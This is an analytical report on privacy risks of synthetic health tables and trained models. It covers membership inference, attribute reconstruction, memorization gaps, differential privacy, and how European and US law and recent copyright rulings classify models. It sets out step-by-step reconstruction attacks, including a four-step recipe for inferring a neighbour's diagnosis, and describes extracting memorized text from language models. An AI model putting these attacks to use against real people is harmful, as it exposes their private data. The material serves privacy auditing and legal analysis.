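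Learning that a page was in a web corpus seldom reveals anything confidential, because the page was usually public already. A confidential file that someone had leaked online would be an exception. Most interest in membership comes from copyright owners and from researchers who want to know whether a model has seen their test questions.

In an example from the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, someone analyses a supposedly anonymous dataset about the members of a rowing club and infers that it included Alex, who must therefore belong to the club. The inference is about one person, and it relies on the data, since there would be no membership to detect without Alex's record. Whether it also affects Alex's rights and interests depends on facts that the EDPB leaves out. Belonging to a rowing club is harmless for most people, but perhaps not for someone claiming sick pay for a bad back.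 Inferring that someone is in a registry of HIV patients would clearly affect their rights and interests.

The EDPB adds that membership inference can be a first step towards other inferences. It describes a table that counts diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. If everyone in a group has the same illness, an outsider who knows a woman's group and knows that she is in the table can work out her diagnosis. Without knowing that she is in it, the outsider can only guess. The research institute in the EDPB's running example relies partly on the argument that nobody knows who is in its table. A successful membership attack would defeat that argument, even if it revealed nothing else.

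## Reconstructing hidden attributes from synthetic tables

In a reconstruction attack, also called attribute inference, someone who knows a few of a person's attributes, as a neighbour might, uses a released synthetic table to work out the others. A membership attacker needs the person's complete record and learns only whether it was in the training set. Ganev and De Cristofaro treat reconstruction as the practical test of the "inferences" risk in European guidance on anonymity, and use membership inference to test linkability.

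### Training a predictor on the released table

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, framed the attack as an ordinary prediction problem in which the released table supplies the training data. Suppose a neighbour of the 71-year-old man knows his age, sex, postcode and marital status, and wants to know whether he has diabetes. The attack takes four steps:

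1. Download the hospital's 10,000 synthetic rows.
2. Train a classifier on those rows to predict the diabetes column from the age, sex, postcode and marital status columns.
3. Enter the man's real age, sex, postcode and marital status, and read off the prediction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for his prescriptions, his weight and every other hidden column.

The attacker never needs a real patient's record. The choice of classifier affects what the attack can find. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, mostly learns general patterns. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the synthetic row most like the target and copies that row's values for the hidden attributes, so it works best when the table contains copies of real records.

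A correct prediction doesn't show that the attacker learned the attribute from the man's own record. Stadler and colleagues therefore measured the attack's success on each target with and without the target's record in the data, and defined the attacker's advantage as the difference. They tested five unusual patients from Texas hospital records, with length of stay and race as the hidden attributes. For length of stay, synthetic tables hid almost everything that the real records would have revealed. For race, synthetic tables gave little extra protection. In the case they examined closely, this was because even the real records gave the attacker little advantage, since the patient's race could be guessed about as well from other attributes when the patient was missing from the data.

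### Solving for a whole column

*A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher, 2023) describes another attack, which infers a hidden yes-or-no column for everyone in the dataset at once. The attacker already knows everyone's other attributes. The attack relies on the fact that a useful synthetic table must reproduce the real table's statistics.

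Suppose a dataset has only three patients. Ben is a man under 65, Carl is a man over 65 and Dora is a woman over 65. The synthetic table indicates that half the men have diabetes and that everyone over 65 does. Carl and Dora must therefore have diabetes, and since only one of the two men has it, Ben doesn't.

The real attack uses thousands of statistics, each slightly wrong. It gives each person i an unknown value t_i between 0 and 1. For each statistic j, the error e_j is the difference between the figure in the synthetic table and the figure the t values would produce. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, finds the t values that minimise the total error, Σ|e_j|. The attacker then rounds each t_i to 0 or 1. Statistics that combine three attributes, such as the share of married, employed people who have a degree, worked best.

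Annamalai and colleagues replaced the target's secret value with a coin flip before training the generator, so that knowledge of the population could not help anyone guess it. Any success rate reliably above 50% therefore had to come from the target's own record. They ran this test 500 times on datasets of 1,000 records, choosing targets at random among people whose known attributes were unique.

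The attack did best against RAP, a method that adjusts synthetic rows until their statistics match the real ones. With a million synthetic rows, it recovered the secret value 87.4% of the time in Californian census data and 94.8% of the time in records of San Francisco fire department calls. With 1,000 rows the rates were 72.2% and 73.0%, and with 100 rows about 55%. A larger sample gives more accurate statistics, so the drug company, which can draw as many rows as it likes, is more likely to recover the value than the neighbour. The attack failed against CTGAN, a generative adversarial network, but CTGAN's output was too inaccurate for most research. A differentially private version of RAP, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one record, reduced the attack's accuracy on census data to chance at ε = 10.

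This attacker knows a lot about everybody in the dataset. Annamalai and colleagues consider that realistic when an organisation publishes several versions of the same data, as statistical agencies sometimes do. Setting the hidden attribute by coin flip may also create combinations of attributes that are rarer than real ones, which could make the hidden attribute easier or harder to recover. The results are still good evidence that leakage can affect ordinary people, because the targets were not chosen for being outliers.

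### The 2026 benchmark

Earlier studies of reconstruction used different attacks, data and measures, so nobody could compare their results. Golob and colleagues ran fourteen attacks against thirteen ways of producing a releasable table, on five datasets: two census extracts, a health survey with questions about diabetes, a survey of business owners and a set of housing statistics. The attacker knew between 3 and 16 attributes of each target. The team's attacks won the 2025 Collaborative Research Cycle, a contest organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which teams attack protected tables.

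Plain accuracy is a poor measure of reconstruction attacks. If 50 of 1,000 patients have an illness, an attacker who always answers "no" is 95% accurate and has learned nothing. Golob and colleagues therefore weight each correct answer by n/count(v), where n is the number of records and count(v) is the number with the value v. Here a correct "yes" gets a weight of 1,000/50 = 20 and a correct "no" gets 1,000/950, or about 1.05. The score is the attacker's total weight as a percentage of the total available.

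Each possible value then carries the same total weight, so the score is the average of the attack's success rates on each value. Always answering "no" scores 50. An attacker who finds half of the ill patients and correctly answers "no" for 90% of the others scores 70. For a column with C possible values, always giving the same answer scores 100/C, so scores for different columns and datasets aren't directly comparable.

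The team's strongest attack, CoBP-RA, starts with a random forest's prediction for each hidden column, then revises the predictions jointly, using the combinations of values in the synthetic rows most like the target. If the forest predicts a patient's prescription with high confidence but the diagnosis with low confidence, the attack can use the prescription to infer the diagnosis. Across the tables made from the larger of the team's two main census samples, CoBP-RA scored 28.2 on average, compared with 26.5 for the random forest alone and about 10 for always guessing the most common value.

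The method that produced the table affected attack scores far more than the choice of attack did. The three best attacks on any one table were typically within three points of each other, whereas the same random forest scored 16.0 against a heavily noised table and 52.3 against one made by cell suppression, an older de-identification method. Combining attacks didn't help. An attacker who knew which attack to trust for each person would have gained 11.4 points, but the known attributes didn't indicate which one to trust.

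### The memorization gap

The memorization gap is an attack's success on members minus its success on non-members from the same population. In the income test by Golob and colleagues, each score averages three attacks over five separate samples of 1,000 records from the Adult dataset, a 1994 US census extract. The last column gives the range of gaps compatible with the variation between samples.

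| Release method | Members | Non-members | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 | 17.6 to 22.4 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 | 10.9 to 16.1 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 | 10.8 to 15.3 |
| ARF | 65.9 | 63.6 | 2.3 | −3.2 to 7.8 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 | −2.4 to 5.7 |
| MST, ε = 10 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 1.0 | −3.3 to 5.3 |
| CTGAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 | −1.9 to 2.9 |

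TabDDPM and Synthpop score about the same on non-members because both tables preserve the link between income and attributes such as education and occupation.

Synthpop fits a decision tree for each column and draws each new value from a group of similar people, so one synthetic row usually mixes values from many records. TabDDPM instead learns whole rows at once with a large neural network, trained in this experiment for 200,000 steps on only 1,000 records. Golob and colleagues suggest that such a network encodes individuals whose combinations of attributes are rare. The attacker can then find a synthetic row that is close to a member's real record and contains the correct income, while no such row exists for a non-member.

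Cell suppression leaks for a simpler reason, which is that it removes a record if fewer than five people share its identifying attributes and releases the rest unchanged. Attacking anyone still in the table therefore takes little more than a lookup. Rank swapping exchanges some numerical values between records and leaves the other columns unchanged.

A 13.5-point gap between members and strangers is much worse than it may sound. Suppose a generator completely exposes some members and reveals no more about the rest than about strangers. TabDDPM's score on strangers is 27.1 points below the maximum, and its score on members is 13.5 points higher, so about half the members would be completely exposed. For cell suppression, the share would be nearly three quarters. The real leak is probably spread less neatly across members.

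The intervals also limit what we can conclude from a small gap. Synthpop's result is compatible with no leakage and with a gap of more than five points. It did much worse on another dataset, nine columns of numerical housing data, where a random forest's error (lower is better) was 0.107 for members and 0.140 for non-members. The gap for TabDDPM was almost identical, with errors of 0.067 and 0.101. So Synthpop doesn't consistently leave members unexposed, and a test on one column can't establish that it does.

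The choice of attack matters more here than it did for overall success. On the same housing data, a simple linear model predicted the hidden values reasonably well but showed a gap of only 0.001 for both methods, because a single formula for the whole dataset can't capture the details of one record. CoBP-RA was less accurate but showed gaps of more than 0.11. A hospital that tested its table with the most accurate attack could therefore miss memorization.

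### Noise, scale and prior knowledge

Six of the thirteen methods offer differential privacy, in which a smaller ε means more noise and a stronger guarantee. Raising ε from 0.1 to 10 on the census data increased the attacker's score by 5.7 to 11.4 points, depending on the method and the known attributes. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by between −0.9 and 3.4 points.

Protection levels off near ε = 10 because noise is no longer the main obstacle. MST, for instance, records how pairs of columns vary together. Once its counts are nearly exact, the attacker is limited by what pairs of columns leave out about a whole person. The plateau therefore depends on how these particular methods work. Other mechanisms can reveal a great deal at a lower ε. For example, someone who answers a yes-or-no question truthfully 90% of the time and lies otherwise satisfies differential privacy with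 an ε of only 2.2. Golob and colleagues didn't test neural generators trained with differential privacy, so it is unknown whether those generators level off in the same way. They also cite earlier work in which membership attacks on two of the six methods kept improving up to ε = 1,000.

None of the six methods showed a memorization gap clearly above zero at any ε tested. That fits their privacy guarantee at ε = 1, but at ε = 1,000 the guarantee is so weak that the small gap must be due more to the limited detail the methods capture.

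A larger dataset can make a table safer or more dangerous, depending on how the table is produced. As the health survey grew from 1,000 to 100,000 people, a random forest's score against TabDDPM fell from 75.1 to 47.7, close to the score of 42 for constant guessing. TabDDPM depended less on each person when it had more people to learn from. Against cell suppression, the score rose from 58.6 to 87.1, because more people shared their identifying attributes with at least four others, so more records were released unchanged. The invented hospital's 10,000 patients lie between these sizes, so the hospital can't infer much about its own table from either result.

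Which attributes the attacker knows matters more than how many. On the census data, going from three known attributes to six raised the random forest's score from 12.5 to 28.0, but going from six to ten added less than three points. Six mostly work-related attributes were more useful to the attacker than six demographic ones, while in the health survey demographic attributes were more useful than behavioural ones. Whoever tests the hospital's table has to guess what a neighbour knows, and a poor guess could make the table look safer than it is.

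### Who is exposed

An average score doesn't show who is most at risk. Golob and colleagues ranked people by how unusual their known attributes were and compared the most unusual tenth with everyone else. Against TabDDPM, the attack did 3.4 times as well on the most unusual tenth as on the rest. Compared with its results on white people, it did seven times as well on American Indians and Alaska Natives, who made up about 1% of the census sample. Few synthetic rows share a rare combination of attributes, so those that do are more likely to describe one real person.

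Cell suppression protected many of the people in the smallest groups by deleting their records. American Indians and Alaska Natives scored 4.1 on the team's per-person risk measure, compared with 29.8 for white people and 61.0 for Black people. Even so, the tenth of people with the most unusual records were more than twice as exposed as everyone else. With MST, the risk was much smaller and fairly even across people.

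The 34-year-old woman with the metabolic disorder doesn't fit this account of unusual people, because her age and postcode are ordinary and only her hidden diagnosis is rare. A comparison with membership inference describes her case better. Golob and colleagues tried a simple membership attack, which labels a record a member if a synthetic row lies close to it. With 10,000 census records, its AUC was 0.96 for cell suppression, 0.82 for rank swapping, 0.77 for TabDDPM and 0.50, or chance, for MST. They also used reconstruction as a membership test, on the theory that members' hidden values are easier to recover. Its AUCs were lower for the three methods that leaked, at 0.65, 0.57 and 0.62, and again about 0.50 for MST.

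The two tests broadly agreed on which tables leaked but often disagreed about individual people. For TabDDPM, 3,269 of the 10,000 members ranked in the top half on one test and the bottom half on the other, compared with the 5,000 expected if the tests were unrelated. The people whom only the distance test flagged mostly had ordinary known attributes, rare hidden values and a near-copy in the table, as the woman would if the generator had copied her. Those whom only the reconstruction test flagged were more often unusual, with common hidden values and no close copy.

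An audit that ran only reconstruction attacks could therefore miss the woman. The neighbour might miss her too because, unlike the hospital, the neighbour doesn't have the complete record that the distance test requires.

### Patterns and people

The attack on the man with diabetes would work about as well if he had never been a patient. Many researchers conclude from this that the attack doesn't breach his privacy. Mark Bun, Damien Desfontaines, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues took that position in a 2021 post titled *Statistical inference is not a privacy violation*.

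The argument matters in practice because every useful health table supports such guesses. Epidemiologists routinely make them to fill gaps in patient data, predicting the missing values from the others, and Golob and colleagues note that every improvement in that technique improves the attack. Early researchers sometimes confused the two. Annamalai and colleagues cite a finding by Bargav Jayaraman and David Evans that guessing the most common value beat three of the leading attribute inference attacks.

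Golob and colleagues reply that what an attacker learns about someone can harm them whether or not they were in the data. An employer who correctly guesses that the man has diabetes can treat him just as badly either way. They seem right about the harm, but the objection also seems right about its cause, since leaving out the man's record wouldn't have protected him. The hospital could still have made the guess less certain by publishing larger areas instead of postcodes, though the data would then have been less useful for research. A memorization gap of zero doesn't show how much detail the hospital should publish about a whole group.

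Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, proposed a definition called narcissus resiliency, which does not require deciding in advance what counts as a general pattern. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) explains the motivation with the example of a collection of images so large that any sample from the same source would contain the *Mona Lisa*. An attacker who outputs the painting has reproduced a training image, but the output would match any other sample equally well, so it reveals nothing about this particular sample.

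Let S be the real dataset, T a fresh dataset from the same population, and z whatever the attacker produces after seeing the release made from S. Let R(S, z) = 1 mean that z is a valid reconstruction of something in S. The release process is narcissus-resilient if, for every attacker,

Pr[R(S, z) = 1] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R(T, z) = 1] + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers that set how close the two probabilities must be. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) identifies the central idea as measuring each attacker against its own success on fresh data instead of against one fixed baseline for all attackers.

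Suppose the attacker outputs that a married man of 71 in a certain postcode has diabetes. If T is another large sample of similar patients, the output probably matches someone there too, so it doesn't count as a reconstruction. A row with the woman's age, postcode and rare disorder would match someone in S and almost never anyone in T, so it counts. The definition also avoids a weakness of the EDPB's leave-one-out test because it replaces the entire dataset. In the leave-one-out test, two sisters with the same disorder, or the few patients in a postcode who share an illness, could hide one another's exposure.

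The memorization gap is a practical stand-in for this definition. It compares members with non-members under a single release, so the hospital needs only one generator and a set of patients left out of training. But the gap averages over people and covers only the attacks someone has run, while the definition applies to every possible attacker.

Cohen and colleagues show that two releases can each be Narcissus resilient and still expose everyone's data when combined. Suppose a hospital flips a coin for each patient and publishes the results. It then publishes whether each patient's coin "matches" their HIV status, counting heads as positive. Each list alone is random noise, but anyone with both can read off every patient's status. Differential privacy doesn't fail in this way, because the ε values of separate releases add up to a limit on the total privacy loss. The invented hospital's table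 and its licensed generator are also two releases about the same 10,000 patients, so testing each one separately wouldn't show what the drug company could reconstruct from both.

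## Where the legal categories misclassify data and models

Legislators wrote most privacy statutes with files of records in mind. But attacks also work on models, and lawyers still disagree about whether a file of weights can be personal data. In the example of the invented hospital, the answer determines whether the drug company has duties to the patients from the day it receives the generator, or only once the company draws a row that identifies someone.

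### Hamburg's argument that a model stores no personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) took the firmest position that language models store no personal data. It did so in July 2024, five months before the EDPB issued its opinion on AI models, in a discussion paper titled *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). On that view, keeping a model on a server is not processing under the GDPR, and people have no right to have their data deleted from the model itself. They keep their rights over what users type into a chatbot and what it outputs, and a developer still needs a legal basis for training on personal data.

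Premise 1: A language model stores fragments of words, and a fragment is not about anyone.

The authority's example is a woman called Mia Müller. Software splits her name into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", so the name as such isn't anywhere in the model. The same is true of the hospital's discharge letters, which a computer stores as single characters, none of them about a patient. The information is in their order. A model represents order through the probability it gives to each next token, and those probabilities depend on the weights. Two models can therefore have the same list of tokens even though only one has memorized Mia Müller's phone number.

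Premise 2: Training turns text into general patterns and loses whatever was specific to individuals.

This is about right for most text. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, and the authority concluded that a model stores *no* personal data, so memorized data about a single person is enough to disprove that conclusion. Wei and colleagues came close to such a case when they planted invented biographies in training data and the model repeated birthplaces and other facts it could not have learned elsewhere.

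Premise 3: A model generates its output afresh and does not retrieve anything.

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) contrasts generating text token by token with looking up an entry in a database. It also rejects a comparison with encryption, because a key restores an encrypted text completely, while a model's whole training set can't be restored. But a leak can harm a patient without revealing the whole training set. A compressed photograph can't be restored exactly either, and it still shows a face. Generating each token afresh also makes little difference if the result is nearly always the same. If each of 50 tokens has a 99.9% chance of following the ones before it, the whole passage appears about 95% of the time.

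Premise 4: Information relates to a person only if it serves as a targeted reference to that person.

The authority bases this on Court of Justice cases about IP addresses, exam answers, vehicle identification numbers and the codes that record a web user's consent choices. Each of these points to somebody by design, whereas weights do not. HmbBfDI argues that because weights lack this link, the means available to an attacker don't matter.

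The Court's test is wider than that. As the EDPB summarises it, information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect, and the link may appear only after processing. In one of the board's examples, a company collects taxi locations to plan better routes, not to track drivers. The locations still relate to the drivers because they reveal when each one takes a break. The Hamburg authority also cites Denmark's regulator, which compared a model to a statistical report. That comparison suits a generator that has learned about diabetes from several hundred men, but not one that keeps reproducing data from the only patient with a rare disorder.

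Premise 5: Extraction is too difficult, and possibly too illegal, to count as a means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

The authority's strongest argument is that a correct output may be a coincidence, and that checking it against the training data is usually impossible because developers rarely publish that data. It gives little weight to a 2023 experiment whose queries cost about $200, because that figure excludes the researchers' expertise and time and the comparison with nine terabytes of text. It also says that bypassing a developer's safeguards might be an offence under German law. Luo and colleagues' results support the point about coincidence, since nearly all the contact details their models completed came from prompts that already contained most of the answer.

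Still, only a researcher who wants to prove memorization needs the training data. Somebody who extracts a phone number can dial it without that data. An open-weight model has no access controls to bypass, and Ahmed and colleagues extracted long passages from two of four commercial models without defeating any safeguard. More importantly, the difficulty of extraction varies with the model, the kind of access and the year, so it can justify calling a particular model anonymous, but not all models. The authority advises organisations to add filters against extraction, although it doubts that the extracted records would be personal data.

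The argument also depends on tokens, so it covers only language models. A diffusion model such as TabDDPM works on columns of numbers and categories. The hospital could rely on the Hamburg paper only if it had built its generator from a language model.

### The middle position

Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argued in *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) that attacks that recover training data could make some models personal data in law. The Swiss law firm VISCHER took a similar position in the same month as the Hamburg paper. It argued that a language model contains only the few pieces of personal data that it memorized because they occurred often in training (Vischer, 2024). In VISCHER's view, these data are pseudonymous and the prompt is the key, and whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that key depends on the application.

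This fits the evidence much better than a blanket answer, but frequent occurrence is not the only cause of memorization. The overfitted model in Stibbe and colleagues' experiment memorized patients who each had only one history in the data. A small hospital's model could therefore memorize people who appear nowhere on the web.

The idea of a key also fits the Court's relative approach. A longer prompt extracts more memorized text from the same weights, so an attacker who knows a lot may be able to read text that others can't. But if anyone can download the model, the distinction between holders mostly disappears, because anyone who reposts the weights may be passing them to someone who can identify people.

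The woman with the metabolic disorder could then ask thousands of people to erase her from their copies, and hardly any of them could do it without retraining. The Hamburg position avoids this difficulty, which is probably much of its appeal. But the difficulty is a reason to limit what the law demands of people who merely hold a copy, and it has no bearing on what the copy contains.

Most regulators have moved the other way. BfDI (2025), Germany's federal data protection commissioner, opened a consultation on AI models by stating that they can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. In its 2025 guidance on the status of AI models, CNIL accepts that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data, because they can memorize it, and asks developers to test for memorization by attacking their models. It also says that a system built around such a model may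 fall outside the GDPR if filters and other measures make extraction unlikely enough. In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the state's bills on personal information in AI models, expressed dismay at the Hamburg paper, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*.

### Song lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

Copyright law raises the related question of whether a model contains a copy of a work it was trained on. Two courts gave opposite answers in November 2025.

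GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court ruled that memorizing lyrics in a model is itself an act of reproduction, according to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025). An exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not the training. The court was convinced that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in two versions of GPT-4 and ordered OpenAI to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court pointed to the probabilities of the tokens in the lyrics, which were "often close to 100%". Reproducing the lyrics in answer to simple prompts was a further infringement,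 as Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) explains.

Cooper and colleagues measured extraction from books in a similar way. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court mistook incidental memorization for copying and stretched the word "reproduction" too far. This may be a good objection in copyright, where the purpose of an exception matters, but it wouldn't help the hospital, because the GDPR's definition of personal data makes no exception for data kept by accident.

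In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court found, on the evidence, that the model's weights never contained or stored infringing copies of Getty's photographs (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can be an "article" in copyright law, but held that it infringes only if it is or contains a copy, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*.

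The courts disagree less than the results suggest. According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty never claimed that the model stored its photographs. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because training it in Britain would have infringed copyright. So nobody tried to show the London court that a particular picture was in the weights, whereas GEMA had presented the Munich court with particular songs. The English finding is therefore weak evidence about what image generators store in general, and Carlini and colleagues had already extracted near-copies of some heavily duplicated training images from Stable Diffusion.

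Neither ruling is final. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal, according to The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. A central issue is whether a model must store an actual copy of a work to count as a copy itself. OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. In July 2026 the regional court that ruled against OpenAI largely sided with GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno, and that judgment is open to appeal, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026).

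The Munich reasoning applies only partly to privacy. A court can infer that a song is in the weights because a model is very unlikely to produce several verses by chance. The same inference would work for a patient's complete discharge letter, but not for a one-word diagnosis, which a model might well produce by chance. To show that the diagnosis was memorized, a regulator would need to compare models trained with and without the patient's record. Data protection also covers much smaller items than copyright does, such as a phone number, which is personal data but not an original work.

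### Matching legal risks to attacks

Ganev and De Cristofaro pair each of the three risks in the 2014 European opinion on anonymisation with an attack that would demonstrate it. They borrow the "motivated intruder" from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. This intruder is a competent, determined person with suitable resources who tries to identify people. The EDPB's 2026 draft covers the same attacks, but in different places.

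| Legal risk | Attack that Ganev and De Cristofaro match to it | Where the EDPB's draft deals with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Differencing: compare a model's behaviour with and without one person's record | No Inference, as a way to test whether an inference relies on that record |
| Linkability | Membership inference | No Inference |
| Inferences | Attribute inference | No Inference |
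| All of these | Reconstruction of complete records | No Inference, as the recovery of records from aggregate data |

In a differencing attack, the attacker queries a model repeatedly and looks for outputs that are oddly specific or that recur, as the drug company might find with a certain rare disorder. The attacker then checks whether those outputs disappear when the model's data excludes the suspected record.

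The disagreement about how to classify membership inference can change whether a generator passes. Ganev and De Cristofaro classify it as linkability because a successful attack links a record to the model's training data. They call it a proxy because it doesn't test whether somebody could match synthetic rows to an outside database. The EDPB puts it under No Inference, where an inference that affects nobody doesn't count. Suppose an attack reliably picks out the hospital's 10,000 training patients from the other 10,000. The generator fails under linkability, but under No Inference the hospital can argue that learning who is in a random half of its patients is harmless.

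The EDPB's classification of membership inference seems more accurate, because the attacker learns a new fact about a person. Even when membership itself is harmless, a hospital should not ignore a successful attack, because it shows that the model depends on individual records, and some of that dependence may concern diagnoses. HmbBfDI disregards membership inference because it shows only that a record was probably used for training, not that the model stores it. That is correct about storage, but it matters less to regulators who ask what an outsider can learn.

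Whether synthetic data and models count as anonymous therefore depends almost entirely on No Inference, the criterion with the most qualifications. Neither Ganev and De Cristofaro nor the EDPB gives a universal threshold for how successful an attack must be before the data counts as personal.

### Five releases under three laws

Suppose a company covered by Utah's act, an American hospital covered by HIPAA and a European hospital covered by the GDPR each make the same five releases: a table from the diffusion model TabDDPM, a table of real records protected by cell suppression, a table from MST with differential privacy at ε = 10, an open-weight language model, and the same kind of model behind a filtered interface. The tables leave out every identifier on HIPAA's Safe Harbor list.

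| Release | Utah | HIPAA | GDPR, on the EDPB's reading | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion table | De-identified on the vendors' reading; otherwise only if no row is linkable to a person | De-identified under Safe Harbor | Probably personal | Memorization gap 13.5 points; membership AUC 0.77 |
| Cell-suppressed table | De-identified if not reasonably linkable, with a public promise and contracts | De-identified under Safe Harbor | Probably personal | Gap 20.0 points; AUC 0.96 |
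| Differentially private table | De-identified on either reading | De-identified under Safe Harbor | Probably anonymous | Gap 1.0 point, within chance; AUC 0.50 |
| Open-weight language model | No clear rule | No clear rule; an expert could assess it | Personal if extraction of anyone's data is a realistic risk; never personal in Hamburg's view | About 0.6% of random book passages, but nearly all of *1984* |
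| Language model behind filters | No clear rule for the model; outputs judged separately | The same as for the open weights | Weights unchanged; lower risk from queries | 4.0% to 95.8% of one novel in the best runs on four commercial models |

The gaps and AUCs come from the census experiments by Golob and colleagues, and the book figures come from Cooper, Ahmed and their colleagues. The two language-model rows describe different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much a filter removes. The GDPR entries are predictions of what a regulator would conclude from the draft guidelines. At ε = 10 the formal guarantee for the MST table is weak, and "probably anonymous" is based mainly on the attacks having failed.

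HIPAA gives all three tables the same status, although the memorization gap ranges from 1 point to 20. The European column matches the measurements best because the EDPB asks about something close to what the experiments measure, but it is also the hardest to apply. A lawyer could fill in the HIPAA column in an afternoon, while the European column requires trained generators, held-out patients and someone who can run the attacks.

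The entries in Utah's column depend on how a court reads one sentence. Under the vendors' reading, TabDDPM's table doesn't need the public promise and contracts that the cell-suppressed table needs.

Language models fit poorly into legal categories throughout the United States. Safe Harbor requires a hospital to delete names and ZIP codes, but a file of weights has no column to delete. If the hospital fine-tuned its model on letters that still contained names, the model might output them. The checklist has no rule for whether the file then "contains" a name. Under Utah's wording, weights are literally data that a computer algorithm generated, so the argument that vendors use for synthetic tables would cover the model as well.

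### Where status and leakage part

The vendors read Utah's rule as classifying data by its origin. On that reading, TabDDPM's table would be synthetic and a rank-swapped table would be a set of edited patient records, even though their memorization gaps are almost the same. MST's table would also be synthetic, but the tests detected hardly any leakage from it. A rule based on how far the output depends on one person would group these tables quite differently. The EDPB does consider this dependence, and it also tells controllers not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people are still identifiable in it.

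Another mismatch comes from judging a dataset without considering the model that generated it. Annamalai and colleagues recovered secret values more often when they drew more rows, so even if the hospital's published table received a favourable opinion, the drug company might still recover them by drawing more rows from the model later.

A table's legal status also passes to whatever people build from it. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on synthetic data made it easier to extract personal details and infer membership. A company that trains a second model on a legally anonymous table has no reason to test that model, and the Hamburg authority recommends synthetic data for fine-tuning where it is suitable. The inherited status could also weaken enforcement in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission relies on missing consent when it asks a company to delete a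 model. Ganev and De Cristofaro describe a warning by Whitney and Norman that companies can use synthetic data to get around consent and obscure where data came from.

Safe Harbor's list of identifiers misses rare combinations of other attributes. Race isn't on the list, although American Indians and Alaska Natives were far more exposed than white people when Golob and colleagues attacked a table generated by TabDDPM. A hospital could remove all eighteen identifiers and still leave the columns that made those people easy to attack. Expert Determination is better because a competent expert would look at the small groups first.

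Even so, an expert certifies that the risk of identification is "very small", and HIPAA doesn't specify whose risk. If the hospital's generator copied one patient out of 10,000, the average risk would be one in 10,000, which many experts would call very small, but the copied patient would be almost certain to be exposed. European guidance requires protection for every individual, yet the evidence companies offer is nearly always an average. Ganev and De Cristofaro call it a fallacy that "generalization implies privacy", because a model can predict new cases very well on average and still have memorized a few old ones.

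American state acts also give weight to a data holder's promises, but a promise matters only if it changes what somebody can do. When a company publishes a cell-suppressed table and promises never to re-identify anyone, the promise makes it no harder for a neighbour to look someone up. Certificates can mislead in the same way. Zhao and colleagues list one vendor whose verification consists of SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications, which show that the company handles data securely but not what its synthetic tables reveal.

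Contractual promises can reduce risk. A drug company that lets the hospital audit its use of the generator poses less risk than one that doesn't. The EDPB asks that such contracts be reliable, verifiable and enforceable. But Europe has a similar problem, because it gives statutory bans more weight than contracts. Parliament could make some data anonymous for law-abiding holders by banning re-identification, even though the data itself would be unchanged.

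The EDPB does limit this. In one of its examples, a media company wants to give a local authority data that could be linked to people only by using the company's own files. The law forbids anyone to break into those files, and the authority can be trusted to obey. But hackers have attacked such companies before, and the company's security is out of date. Hackers could both intercept the shared data and steal the files, so the data wouldn't be anonymous for them. The company therefore decides to upgrade its network and test again.

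The remaining mismatch develops over time. Safe Harbor sets no date for reassessing a table, although attacks keep improving, and LiRA was a large jump over earlier methods. European law does allow a status to change. The EDPB says that if identification becomes likely enough, formerly anonymous data is personal again and its controller is accountable for processing it. The board recommends safety margins and periodic reassessment, but only as good practice. It doesn't expect controllers to repeat assessments they made under the 2014 opinion, and most of those assessments predate modern generators.

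Reassessment also does little to protect a public table. If a better attack appears in 2030, the hospital can take its table off the website, but it can't recall the copies that researchers have downloaded. It could at least include a right of withdrawal in the contract for the licensed generator.

### Data that the law restricts for little reason

The legal categories can also be too broad. Read literally, California's wording on inference would restrict any table that supports a guess about the man with diabetes. European guidance uses an example to avoid this error. The statement "green is a popular colour" lets someone infer that a man called Connor likes green, which is information about Connor, but nobody would conclude that the statement is his personal data.

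The differentially private table shows the problem with rules that don't take measured leakage into account. A Californian company that published it would need a public promise and a contract with every recipient, just as it would for a table that leaked badly. A cautious American hospital might also delete exact admission dates from it to satisfy Safe Harbor, even though a date sampled from noisy counts is not any particular patient's admission date. Researchers studying seasonal illness would then lose the column they wanted. The hospital could keep the dates under Expert Determination, but it would need an expert's assessment.

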